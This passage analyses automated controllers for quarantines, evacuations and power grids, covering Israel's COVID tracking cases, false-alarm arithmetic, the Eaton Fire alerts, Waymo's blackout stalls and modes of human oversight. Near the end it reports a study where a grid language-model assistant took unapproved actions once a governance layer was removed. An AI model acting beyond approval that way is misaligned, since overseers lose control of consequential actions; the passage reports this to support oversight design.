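That July, Parliament passed a law with several safeguards, which the court describes in its second major ruling on the subject, *בג"ץ 6732/20* (2021). The government could authorise tracking for at most 21 days at a time, and only if there was no suitable alternative and more than 200 people a day were testing positive. If the Health Ministry rejected an appeal, it had to give reasons within 24 hours. The law also barred the security agency from checking whether people stayed in isolation.

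In practice, the government renewed its authorisation without a break. It argued that tracking was faster than interviews, which began three to seven hours after a diagnosis and could take another four to twelve hours. Interviews also depended on the patient's memory and willingness to talk. But the country had about 3,000 interviewers by October 2020. That month, its privacy authority recommended using tracking only for patients who did not cooperate, and the government refused.

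On 1 March 2021 the court imposed much the same limit, leaving the law in place but giving the government two weeks to stop tracking everybody. *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva, gives the vote as six to one. According to an AFP report in Courthouse News, the judges found that the tool now did more harm than good because it was flawed and interviews had improved. The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, replied that it had saved 500 lives. Even if it had, the court had to judge what tracking would add in March 2021, when Israel had far more interviewers and was vaccinating its population.

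### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system monitors 100,000 people in quarantine and 1% of them leave home on a given day. It catches 90% of those who leave and wrongly flags 2% of those who stay.

- Of the 1,000 people who leave, it catches 900.
- Of the 99,000 who stay at home, it flags 1,980.
- It raises 2,880 alarms, and 1,980 ÷ 2,880, or 69%, are false.

Most of the people this system flags have done nothing wrong, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate for people who obey the rules. As more people obey the rules, a larger share of the flags are false.

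| Share who leave home | True alarms | False alarms | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 96% |

If every alarm led to an automatic fine, the system would wrongly fine 1,980 people a day. If the errors fell at random, about a quarter of the people who never went out would be fined at least once over two weeks. In practice, the same few people with poor phone reception might be fined repeatedly. Breaking a US federal quarantine order can bring a fine of up to $100,000, up to a year in jail, or both. To bring the share of alarms that are false down to 10%, engineers would have to cut the share of compliant people wrongly flagged each day from 2% to about 0.1%.

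Phoning the people a system flags costs less than making the system 20 times as accurate. Suppose the calls clear 95% of the false alarms but also wrongly clear 10% of the real violators. That leaves 99 false alarms and 810 true ones, so about 11% of the remaining cases are false. An official can then visit the remaining homes before anyone considers a penalty.

However, this lets 90 more violators escape, on top of the 100 the system missed. At three minutes each, the calls would take 144 hours a day, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts. An automated voice could make most of the calls, provided anyone who disputes the alarm can speak to a person.

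Calls are also a mild form of monitoring. U.S. Courts' *How Location Monitoring Works* ranks computerised calls to a landline as the least restrictive technology American courts use to supervise people at home.

### Red codes for bank depositors in Zhengzhou

Officials can misuse a quarantine system even if it raises no false alarms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese cities gave each resident a coloured health code on a phone app. A green code let people travel and enter buildings, while a red one barred them from both and could lead to quarantine.

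In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in June to demand their money, many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had neither tested positive nor been near an outbreak. Some depositors who had only scanned a Zhengzhou code from another city also got red codes. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary authority found that officials had assigned red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority, and it punished five officials.

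People with access to the system decided who would get a red code, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped. A designer can make this kind of misuse harder by having the controller require a medical reason, such as a positive test or a documented contact, and a health officer's signature for every restriction. The controller should also alert an outside body when someone restricts hundreds of people at once with no outbreak to explain it. A determined government could remove these checks, but it would need more people's help, and some of them might refuse.

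### The case for automating enforcement

Speed is an advantage in an epidemic because an infected person may pass on the disease before an interviewer calls. Consistency is also an advantage, since a controller that applies one rule to every address would not leave two favoured buildings out of a cordon, as San Francisco's officials did.

Perhaps the best argument for monitoring is that it can replace detention. In March 2021 Israel passed a law letting people returning from abroad choose between wearing an electronic bracelet at home and going to a quarantine hotel, according to a report cited in AlgorithmWatch's *ADM systems and the COVID-19 pandemic in Israel*. Most people would rather wear the bracelet than spend two weeks in a hotel, and the bracelet is also easier to justify under the European Court's last-resort test.

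This argument works only if the people who get bracelets would otherwise have been in hotels. Monitoring is cheap, so officials may use it on people they would have trusted to stay at home. It can also discourage officials from developing less intrusive methods. Israel's Health Ministry had a voluntary app that kept location data on the user's phone. About 1.5 million people downloaded the first version, but only 22,000 downloaded the second, according to Toch. The government was less motivated to invest in alternatives because it had the security agency's tool, according to Verfassungsblog.

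Using software to check on people whom a health officer has already placed in quarantine is much easier to justify than using it to find contacts as Israel did. Checking on a quarantined person requires only that person's data, and a phone call can correct most errors. Israel's method of finding contacts requires data about nearly everyone, and people confined by mistake have no way of knowing why.

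### What people in quarantine are owed

People in quarantine give up their freedom mainly for other people's benefit. Under the principle of reciprocity, the public owes them support in return, so that they do not also lose income, medical care or food. The CDC's 2017 rule requires the agency to arrange adequate food and water, suitable accommodation, medical treatment and a means of communication. Taiwan paid people NT$1,000 (about $33) for each day of quarantine if they followed the rules.

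The CDC's duty to provide support explicitly covers people who are apprehended or held in quarantine or isolation, but not people on conditional release, who may be at home with a tracker but without enough food. An agency that replaces detention with electronic monitoring could therefore avoid paying for support as well as guards, but it should still provide the support.

Support also counts as a milder measure under the last-resort test. If someone goes out every evening to buy insulin, delivering it will probably keep them at home, and officials who have not tried this cannot claim that only detention would work. When a controller detects that someone has left home, the first call should therefore be to ask whether they need anything.

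### What a controller may do alone

A wrongful fine or two-week confinement is harder to put right than a brief inconvenience. A person should therefore make any decision that adds to someone's burden, but a controller can act alone when it helps people, asks them questions or releases them on time.

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send reminders, or order food and medicine | Controller | A mistake costs little |
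| Call after an alarm, and close it if the person is at home | Controller | Clears most false alarms within minutes |
| End monitoring when an order expires | Controller | The order no longer gives it any authority |
| Ask a possible contact to stay at home for 24 hours | Controller | The request lapses unless a health officer confirms it |
| Send someone to the door | Trained official | A visit intrudes on the home and may frighten people |
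| Order, extend or tighten a quarantine | Health officer | Requires medical judgment and a search for milder measures |
| Fine or detain someone | Official or court with legal authority | Requires proof and a chance to answer |

The 24-hour request keeps most of the speed that Israel's government wanted, but it lapses if no health officer confirms the case in time. In Israel, people had to stay isolated while they waited for an answer to their appeal. The message should give the place and time of the supposed contact as precisely as possible without identifying the patient, so that someone who was in London at the time can say so at once. For a disease as deadly as Ebola, a legislature might reasonably make the request binding for those 24 hours.

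Having a person check each case is probably feasible, though officials may object that there are too many. Israel's tracking produced about 10,000 messages a day in the first week of July 2020. At five minutes each, checking them would have taken about 106 health officers working eight-hour shifts. Three months later, the country had about 3,000 interviewers.

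## Ordering an evacuation

An evacuation order is easier to justify than a quarantine because it makes people leave home mainly for their own protection, while a quarantine keeps them at home to protect others. But this is true only if leaving is safer than staying, which is not the case for some people.

### Warnings and mandatory orders

Officials first decide whether to warn people or order them out. In California, an evacuation warning means that people may have to leave soon and that anyone who needs extra time should go now. With an evacuation order, officials tell everyone to leave at once and close the area to the public. A warning is the less restrictive measure while there is still time for an order to follow, because it leaves the choice with the resident.

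A mandatory evacuation order makes leaving a legal duty, but police rarely force people out of their homes. The consequences of refusing depend on local law. Texas, for example, lets a county judge or mayor authorise reasonable force, and people who ignore a mandatory order may have to pay for their own rescue. In many other places, the main practical effect is that people who leave cannot come back until the order ends.

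### Deaths caused by evacuating

In September 2005, weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than two million people fled the Texas coast and the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita. Some sat in traffic for a day or longer in extreme heat. Near Dallas, a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire and 23 of them died. Most of the deaths linked to Rita in Texas came from the evacuation. Published totals range from several dozen to more than a hundred, depending on which deaths from heat, illness and accidents they include.

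After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but dozens of hospital patients and care-home residents died during or soon after hurried transfers. Japanese authorities have recognised more than 2,000 "disaster-related deaths" in Fukushima Prefecture. Families apply for a condolence payment, and local officials decide whether the disaster contributed to the death, for instance through interrupted treatment or exhaustion. The total therefore includes people who fled the earthquake and tsunami, and it misses people whose families never applied. It also doesn't show how many evacuees would have died if they had stayed.

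American investigators separate direct deaths, such as drownings, from indirect ones, which result from unsafe conditions or the loss of normal services. *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* counts 129 deaths in three states after the 2017 storm, of which only 11 were direct. Designers who used only direct deaths to build a controller would underestimate the danger both of moving people and of leaving them in a building without power.

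Evacuating and staying are both most dangerous for frail people. According to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, nursing-home residents who evacuated during Hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike were more likely to die than those who stayed. But 12 residents of a Florida nursing home died after the building lost its air conditioning in Hurricane Irma. Florida then required long-term care facilities to have backup power for cooling.

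Some nursing home residents die in any month, so a fair count of the deaths caused by an evacuation subtracts the usual number. If three people normally die each month in a large home, and five die in the month after an evacuation, the move probably caused about two deaths.

### A threshold for the order

Evacuating a zone costs some expected deaths, M, whether or not the hazard arrives. If it does arrive, having moved people prevents D deaths. When the chance of arrival is p, an order saves lives on average if p × D is greater than M. Officials should therefore give the order when

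p > M ÷ D

In a hypothetical zone, evacuation would cause 0.5 expected deaths, and 20 people would die if everyone stayed and a fire arrived. Evacuating therefore reduces expected deaths when the probability of fire is above 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5%. At a care home next to the zone, moving the residents would cause 2 expected deaths, and 40 residents would die if they stayed and the fire arrived, so the threshold is 5%.

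A single order for both can be wrong. If the chance of fire is 4%, the expected deaths are as follows.

| Plan | Zone | Care home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Everyone leaves | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| The zone leaves and the care home stays | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The care home can also change its threshold. If it arranges ambulances and nurses in advance and so reduces the expected deaths from moving to 0.8, the threshold falls to 2%, and everyone should leave. If it makes the building so fire-resistant that staying would lead to 10 deaths instead of 40, the threshold rises to 20%.

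Forecasters can rarely tell a 2% chance from a 3% one, so the formula is too precise to use as an automatic trigger. It is mainly useful for showing how low the threshold is. An official who waits until a fire will probably reach the zone is using a threshold about 20 times higher than the formula's.

### When waiting helps

Waiting can still be right if better information is on its way. Suppose a reconnaissance flight will establish in an hour whether the fire is heading for the hypothetical zone. By then, smoke will have slowed the roads, so a late evacuation will cause 3 deaths and prevent only 12 of the 20 deaths from the fire. If the fire comes, waiting leads to 11 deaths (3 from the move and 8 among people who don't get out in time). Evacuating immediately causes 0.5 deaths on average, so waiting is better only if the chance of fire is below 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 4.5%.

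If the flight is cancelled, officials gain nothing by waiting, and the threshold for an immediate evacuation order drops back to 2.5%. Officials who lose sight of a fire should therefore order people out sooner. Commanders in Los Angeles County faced this situation in January 2025.

### Which zones leave first

An evacuation should start with the zone that has the least spare time, which may not be the zone nearest the danger. Spare time is the time until the hazard arrives minus the time needed to empty the zone. In a hypothetical case, a fire will reach zone G in three hours and zone H in five. Zone G takes one hour to empty, so it has two hours to spare. Zone H has two care homes and only one road out, so it takes four and a half hours to empty and has only 30 minutes to spare. Officials should start with zone H.

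Ordering every zone out at once would jam the roads, as happened in the evacuation before Hurricane Rita. Once officials have set the order of departure, a controller can assign routes under the same limits on detours and street traffic as in any other emergency.

An alert on a phone does little for someone who cannot drive or get out of bed. During the Eaton Fire in Los Angeles County, sheriff's deputies led city buses through burning areas to evacuate care homes, but they had too few patrol vehicles to cover every neighbourhood. Older residents who did not follow digital alerts were at particular risk. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that, according to a state audit, most of the 31 people who died in the Eaton and Palisades fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities. "Over 50" covers a large share of all adults, so this figure alone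 is weak evidence, but the auditors' advice to plan more targeted help is sound. An earlier state audit, which lawmakers discussed at a hearing whose transcript CalMatters published, had already found California inadequately prepared to protect its most vulnerable residents.

A controller could send buses to care homes before anyone orders an evacuation. An unneeded bus costs little, and a home with a bus already at the door can empty faster.

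### The late orders for west Altadena

The Eaton Fire started at 6:18 pm on 7 January 2025 in the hills near Altadena, a community that Lake Avenue divides into east and west. Los Angeles County has published a synopsis of what happened next, taken from a review by the consultancy McChrystal Group.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 pm | High winds ground all aircraft |
| 6:48 pm | The first alert goes to 12 zones, including Altadena east of Lake Avenue |
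| 7:26 pm | The first evacuation orders go out |
| 10:50 pm | Emergency callers begin reporting fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 am | A building burns west of Lake Avenue, the first that damage records confirm |
| 2:18 am | Firefighters radio that the fire is moving west along the foothills |
| About 3:00 am | Commanders request orders for areas west of Lake Avenue |
| 3:25 am | Those orders go out |
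| After 5:00 am | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Eighteen of the 19 people who died in the Eaton Fire were in west Altadena. The Los Angeles Times (2025) found that west Altadena received no electronic warning before 3:25 am. Some neighbourhoods in the southwest did not get evacuation orders until almost 6 am, according to FireRescue1.

Another consultancy, Citygate, concluded that commanders had not delayed the orders. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) reports that the orders came well before the main front crossed Lake Avenue at around 5:13 am, and that Citygate found no evidence of bias. HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026) reports that the fire chief had initiated the investigation, and that a group of survivors responded to the findings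 by looking to the state attorney general's civil rights investigation for accountability.

Citygate's defence relies on the position of the main front, but wind-blown embers start fires far ahead of it. A building west of Lake Avenue was burning two and a half hours before the order. Commanders may not have known about it, and damage records do not support the earlier emergency calls. But a threshold of a few per cent can be met without confirmed fires. With 90 mph winds, no aircraft and repeated reports of fire, the chance that west Altadena would burn very probably exceeded that threshold before midnight. A state-commissioned timeline supports this, showing that the fire moved towards west Altadena hours earlier than official accounts had said (Fire Safety Research Institute, *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts*, 2025).

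The state audit measured the delay by how close the fire was when phone alerts went out. In the Eaton Fire, nine groups of zones got alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, and all 19 deaths occurred in those zones. One more zone got no alert. In the Palisades Fire, eight zones got late alerts or none, and seven people died in them, though the auditors did not establish that the alerts played a part. A fast-moving fire would cause both late alerts and more deaths, so the overlap does not prove that earlier alerts would have saved everyone.

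In Sonoma County's 2019 Kincade Fire, by contrast, a large evacuation ended with no deaths attributed to the fire. Sonoma County (2023) credits improvements made since 2017 and notes that agencies were already at work because of power shutoffs. Los Angeles had less warning, and its fire spread through dense housing at night.

### Who had authority to give the orders

In Los Angeles County, field commanders from the fire and sheriff's departments decide which zones to evacuate, and the Office of Emergency Management sends the alerts. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that commanders normally radio a dispatcher, who contacts the office. During a major emergency, a representative of the office works beside the commanders and passes on their requests.

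McChrystal Group found that county policies conflicted on who had what authority over evacuations, according to a summary from Los Angeles County (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the review also found the process for informing the public slow and convoluted, and that only four staff had training in the new alert software. The change of software did not appear to cause significant problems during the fires.

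There were two delays that night. Commanders made a request about 42 minutes after the 2:18 am radio report, and the office took about another 25 minutes to send the alert. Software could have removed most of the second delay without making any decisions.

Accounts differ on whether anyone proposed an earlier evacuation. Fire staff in Altadena recall suggesting shortly before midnight that commanders evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but the commanders do not remember this. Investigators later found text messages, sent minutes after a phone call, that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, to the east. In an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), McChrystal Group says the texts do not confirm the suggestion about Altadena. The texts do not rule it out either, because it could have been made on the call, which nobody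 recorded.

Another review, which the governor commissioned, blames no single agency or decision. Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*, asks who is responsible for fixing a system when the failures are spread across all of it. The county has begun to answer that question for evacuation authority. Nicchitta (2025), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*, reports that the sheriff's department has clarified who may issue warnings and orders, and that a county-wide plan assigning these roles was in draft. An AI controller should not go into service before such a plan is final, because it would have no way to determine whose instructions to follow.

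### The alert that reached ten million people

On 9 January 2025, two days after the fires began, the county tried to warn people near a new blaze, the Kenneth Fire, but the message went to nearly ten million people across the county. It announced an evacuation warning for "your area" without naming the area (letter from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025).

The alert software had failed to upload the boundary of the target area, possibly because of a network disruption, and did not warn staff that it was missing. According to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), the county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds but took another 20 minutes to send a corrected message. The software now warns staff before it sends anything county-wide, and the county has added the date and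 time to its message templates.

The warning screen helps, but the software's default when it has no target area matters more. It should send nothing, sound an alarm for staff and ask them to choose the area again. This has to happen within seconds, because delaying a warning is also dangerous.

People who get alerts that don't apply to them may ignore the next one, though studies of hurricane and tornado warnings disagree about how strong this effect is. Any sensible threshold will produce many unnecessary orders. At a 2.5% chance of fire, 39 out of 40 will be unnecessary. Suppose that each of these leads to another 0.1 expected deaths, because some residents will stay put next time. In the invented zone, the threshold becomes (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ (20 + 0.1), or about 3%. False alarms therefore justify a slightly higher threshold, but not waiting until the fire is almost certain to arrive.

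The county-wide alert was a worse kind of false alarm because most recipients had never been at risk. Officials can defend a precautionary order by explaining the danger they saw, but an error like this one gives people good reason to distrust the system. More precise alerts would help, and US mobile providers have until December 2026 to link alerts to maps showing recipients where they are relative to the emergency.

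### People who refuse to leave

Some people in the Los Angeles fires stayed because they trusted their garden hoses, and others because they would not abandon homes that had been in their families for generations. The phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made some residents west of Lake Avenue less willing to leave.

A competent adult who understands the danger has a strong claim to stay, because the home and the life at risk are their own. The claim is weaker if their information is out of date or if others will have to rescue them. Deputies and firefighters in Los Angeles went into streets with thick smoke, fallen trees and downed power lines to fetch people. Officials can tell residents that nobody may come for them, but rescuers often go anyway, so refusing to leave puts rescuers at risk too.

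Nobody may refuse to evacuate on behalf of a child, or of an adult who cannot understand the danger. If a father insists on staying home with his six-year-old, officials should be able to remove the child, by force if necessary, where the law allows it. A person with dementia may need the same protection. For other adults, officials should explain the danger, offer transport and ask about whatever is keeping the person at home, such as a pet or a relative who can't be moved.

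Los Angeles deputies record refusals in a digital tracker introduced in April 2025, or on paper forms when the network is down. These records show rescuers where people remain. They also matter to other controllers, because an evacuated zone is rarely empty. A grid controller that treats it as empty might cut power to a house where someone depends on an oxygen machine, or to the mobile phone masts that carry the next alert. McChrystal Group suggested power shutoffs may be one reason some residents received no alerts in January 2025.

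People who stay after a clear evacuation order can die. New York City ordered people out of its coastal flood zone the day before Hurricane Sandy arrived in 2012. *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* (Casey-Lockyer, Heick and colleagues, 2013) examined 117 deaths across the affected region and found that drowning was the most common cause.

### When people may return

An evacuation order keeps people out of their homes until officials lift it, and the harm of being away grows over time. Suppose that each extra day away causes 0.1 expected deaths in the invented zone through missed treatment and exhaustion, and that a new flare-up would kill 20 people if residents had returned. Officials should keep the zone closed while the daily chance of a flare-up is above 0.5%, and lift the order once it falls below that.

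Gas leaks, fallen power lines and toxic ash may remain after the fire is out, so the controller needs inspection reports as well as a fire forecast. Rather than keep residents out altogether, officials can escort them in to collect medicine or check on a house. They should reopen each zone as soon as it is safe instead of waiting until all of them are.

### What AI can do in a warning system

The Los Angeles County Fire Department is piloting OroraTech, a service that applies AI to data from more than 25 satellites to find hot spots and track fires, including spot fires started by embers. It is meant to help most when aircraft cannot fly. The department's announcement includes no detection times or false-alarm rates, so the benefit is unproven. The department has also added FireGuard, a National Guard satellite programme, to the software its commanders use. FireGuard images appear to show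 spot fires in west Altadena in the early morning of 8 January 2025, before the main front arrived.

Forecasting where a fire will go is harder. Before 2025, official maps did not classify Altadena as a high-hazard area for wildfires, and the land west of nearby Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s. An AI model trained on past fires would have had few examples of what happened there. Such a model should therefore report a range of probabilities, and commanders should act on the upper end when they cannot see the fire.

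A controller can take over much of the work around the decision:

- It can match emergency calls and satellite data to evacuation zones, and alert commanders to any zone with reports of fire but no warning. In Altadena, this could have started at 10:50 pm.
- It can keep a running estimate of each zone's spare time and show which zones are about to run out.
- It can draft alerts in several languages that name the place and time, within the 360 characters that US phone alerts allow.
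- It can send an order as soon as an authorised commander approves it, and check which zones have not received it.

A controller may also send warnings by itself, under a threshold that officials have approved, because a warning leaves people free to stay. Automatic warnings could crowd the roads that commanders need, so commanders can cap the number of zones a controller may warn.

An evacuation order must come from a person with legal authority, because it closes an area and may expose people to force. A person must also make the decisions about care homes, because a doctor or manager there knows which residents could survive the journey.

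## When the controller must hand a decision to a person

Escalation means passing a decision to a person with the authority to make it, as when a controller asks a fire commander to order an evacuation. It protects people only if somebody answers in time and has enough attention left to judge the case. Both become less likely when a whole city needs help at once.

### Four modes of human oversight

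Sharma and Pursiainen divide human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure into four modes.

| Mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits beforehand, then take no routine part | Stabilising a grid within milliseconds |
| Supervised | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
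| Approval required | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service, and other actions where an error could do major harm |
| Human command | Set the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation | Unexpected crises that need political, legal and ethical accountability |

Supervision and approval differ most when nobody responds. A supervised controller carries on, while one that needs approval has to wait. One system can use several modes at once, for example by holding voltage steady on its own while an operator approves every change to the list of power cuts.

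Sharma and Pursiainen name the factors that should decide the mode, such as response time, risk and the consequences of error, but leave it to designers to combine them. One way is to ask four questions about each action, in this order:

1. Did anyone foresee the situation? If no approved rule covers it, people take command and set new goals and limits. Until they do, the controller may use only its fallback, which is what it does when no person answers in time.
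2. Does the action put a burden on a named person? If so, it needs approval.
3. Could it kill or seriously injure someone, or do harm that nobody can reverse within a day? If not, the controller may act under supervision, or fully automatically if it has only seconds.
4. If the possible harm is that serious, can a qualified person answer before waiting does more harm than a mistake would? If so, the action needs approval. If not, the controller follows a rule that officials approved beforehand, and a person reviews the result afterwards.

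The question about named people comes before the question about time, so that a slow health department cannot become a reason for automatic detention.

| Action | Time | Reversible within a day | Worst likely harm | Named people | Foreseen | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch equipment to lower grid voltage | Seconds | Yes | Slight | No | Yes | Fully automated |
| Cut feeders as frequency falls | Under a second | Mostly | Deaths | No | Yes | Fully automated, under a rule approved beforehand |
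| Divert cars around a flooded road | Minutes | Yes | Delay | No | Yes | Supervised |
| Change tomorrow's rota of power cuts | Hours | Mostly | Deaths | No | Yes | Approval |
| Extend someone's quarantine | Hours | No | Lost liberty | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| Share out power after rotation has unexpectedly failed | Hours | No | Many deaths | No | No | Human command |

### How San Francisco's robotaxis stalled

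On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

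| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

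The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But one stopped car can block a junction. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes in situations where, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops the car drove on by itself.

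People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The surge also tied up Waymo's hotline for first responders. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls was not yet in force.

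A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert at Waymo, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, a Waymo director explained in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by priority. It would not disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would add capacity. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had also withheld the number of stalled cars. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later.

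Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo's own timeline supports this, since it suspended service almost an hour after the surge. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman urged regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

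Later events suggest that fixing the response to dark signals was not enough. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the city (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). That time, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Reducing the fleet early limits how many cars can get stuck, whatever the cause.

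### The arithmetic of a queue

Waymo has not said how many requests its staff received, so here is a hypothetical example. A control centre has 20 staff who take 30 seconds over each request, so they clear 40 a minute. During a blackout, 1,000 devices each send one request, spread evenly over five minutes. When the last request arrives, staff have cleared 200 and 800 are still waiting, so the last device waits 20 minutes.

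While the surge lasts, the wait for a device that asks after t minutes is

Wait = t × (requests per minute ÷ requests cleared per minute − 1)

Here that is 4t, so a device that asks after one minute waits four. More staff and fewer requests both help.

| Change | Requests per minute | Cleared per minute | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Twice the staff | 200 | 80 | 7.5 minutes |
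| Half the requests | 100 | 40 | 7.5 minutes |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 1.25 minutes |
| Five times the staff | 200 | 200 | No queue |
| One decision settles 80% of requests | 40 | 40 | No queue |

On an ordinary day, when 10 devices a minute send requests for unrelated reasons, the same 20 people would be idle three-quarters of the time. Managers who plan for average demand will therefore think they have plenty of staff.

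Delays can also create more requests. Smith saw some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the San Francisco jams, and suspected that poor handling of the queue had made delays spiral. If every ten requests in the example cause three more, the total grows to 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1,430. The longest wait is then about 31 minutes, even if all the extra requests arrive within the same five minutes.

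### Keeping the queue short

In a blackout, many devices send the same request for the same reason, so one decision can settle most of the requests. A supervisor might allow every car in the affected area to treat dark signals as four-way stops until 9 pm. Waymo's regional outage setting works much like this. Because one bad decision would affect every junction, the approval should cover a limited area, expire at a set time and exclude places that need individual judgment, such as tram crossings.

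The control centre can also refuse repeat requests from the same device and move cars that are blocking an ambulance to the front of the queue. If 50 of the 1,000 cars are blocking one, their requests arrive at 10 a minute and staff can help them almost at once. The last car still waits 20 minutes, but it can be one in an empty side street.

The controller needs to switch to its fallback before the queue gets long. It can predict the wait by dividing the number of waiting requests by the number that staff clear each minute. If a car can safely stand still for two minutes, the limit in the example is 80 waiting requests, which the queue reaches after 30 seconds.

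Drills test whether these arrangements work. A 2025 paper quoted by Smart Cities Dive and co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley urges officials to check before an emergency whether robotaxi companies can meet their obligations. A drill should have hundreds of devices send requests for help at once, because a test with one stalled car would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco.

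### Choosing a safe fallback

Stopping is a natural fallback for one self-driving car that can't handle a situation, but hundreds of cars stopping can close a city's streets. A designer should therefore ask what happens if every device uses its fallback at the same time. Smith argues that regulators should arguably class a car as less than fully self-driving if it simply pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not.

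| Nobody answers about | Poor fallback | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A car approaching a dark signal | Stop at the junction | Pull over before the junction, or cross under an approved rule |
| The next round of power cuts | Keep the same areas off | Follow the published rota |
| Someone who may have been exposed to an infection | Keep them at home | Let the request to stay at home lapse |
| A fire nearing a zone with no evacuation order | Send nothing | Send a warning and call the next commander on the list |

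The controller must not treat a person's silence as approval. In the better fallbacks, it either follows a rule that someone with authority has already approved or does less than it asked to do. The fallback must also work without a connection. Smith points out that Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help if the blackout had brought down wireless networks.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

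Approval helps only if the reviewer notices when the controller is wrong. Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. In a 1999 laboratory experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored simulated flight instruments, and some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than students working without one. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Professional grid operators might do better than students, but they also have more to keep track of in a real emergency.

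Sharma and Pursiainen cite crisis research showing that stress makes people's attention more selective and lowers their tolerance for complexity. They warn that a constant stream of alerts can also cause delays and misreadings. Too little work is also a problem. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe operators who lose touch with a system because it has run reliably without them. When they suddenly have to intervene, they don't know what has gone wrong or where.

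Suppose a controller makes 1,000 proposals and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer with time to check might catch 16 of the errors, while one with 30 seconds per proposal might catch six. The other 14 would then go ahead with a person's approval, which would make them look safer than they are. None of the research above gives a catch rate for real infrastructure emergencies, so a designer should assume a low one until drills show otherwise.

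*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes judging how stretched operators are from data their work platform already collects, and sending them decisions accordingly. This is a sensible response to fatigue, provided managers don't also use the data to discipline staff.

The agent should not be able to skip the human reviewer. In tests reported in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), a separate software layer reliably stopped a grid assistant from taking unapproved actions, but the same model took them when the layer was removed.

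### Agents that ration their calls for help

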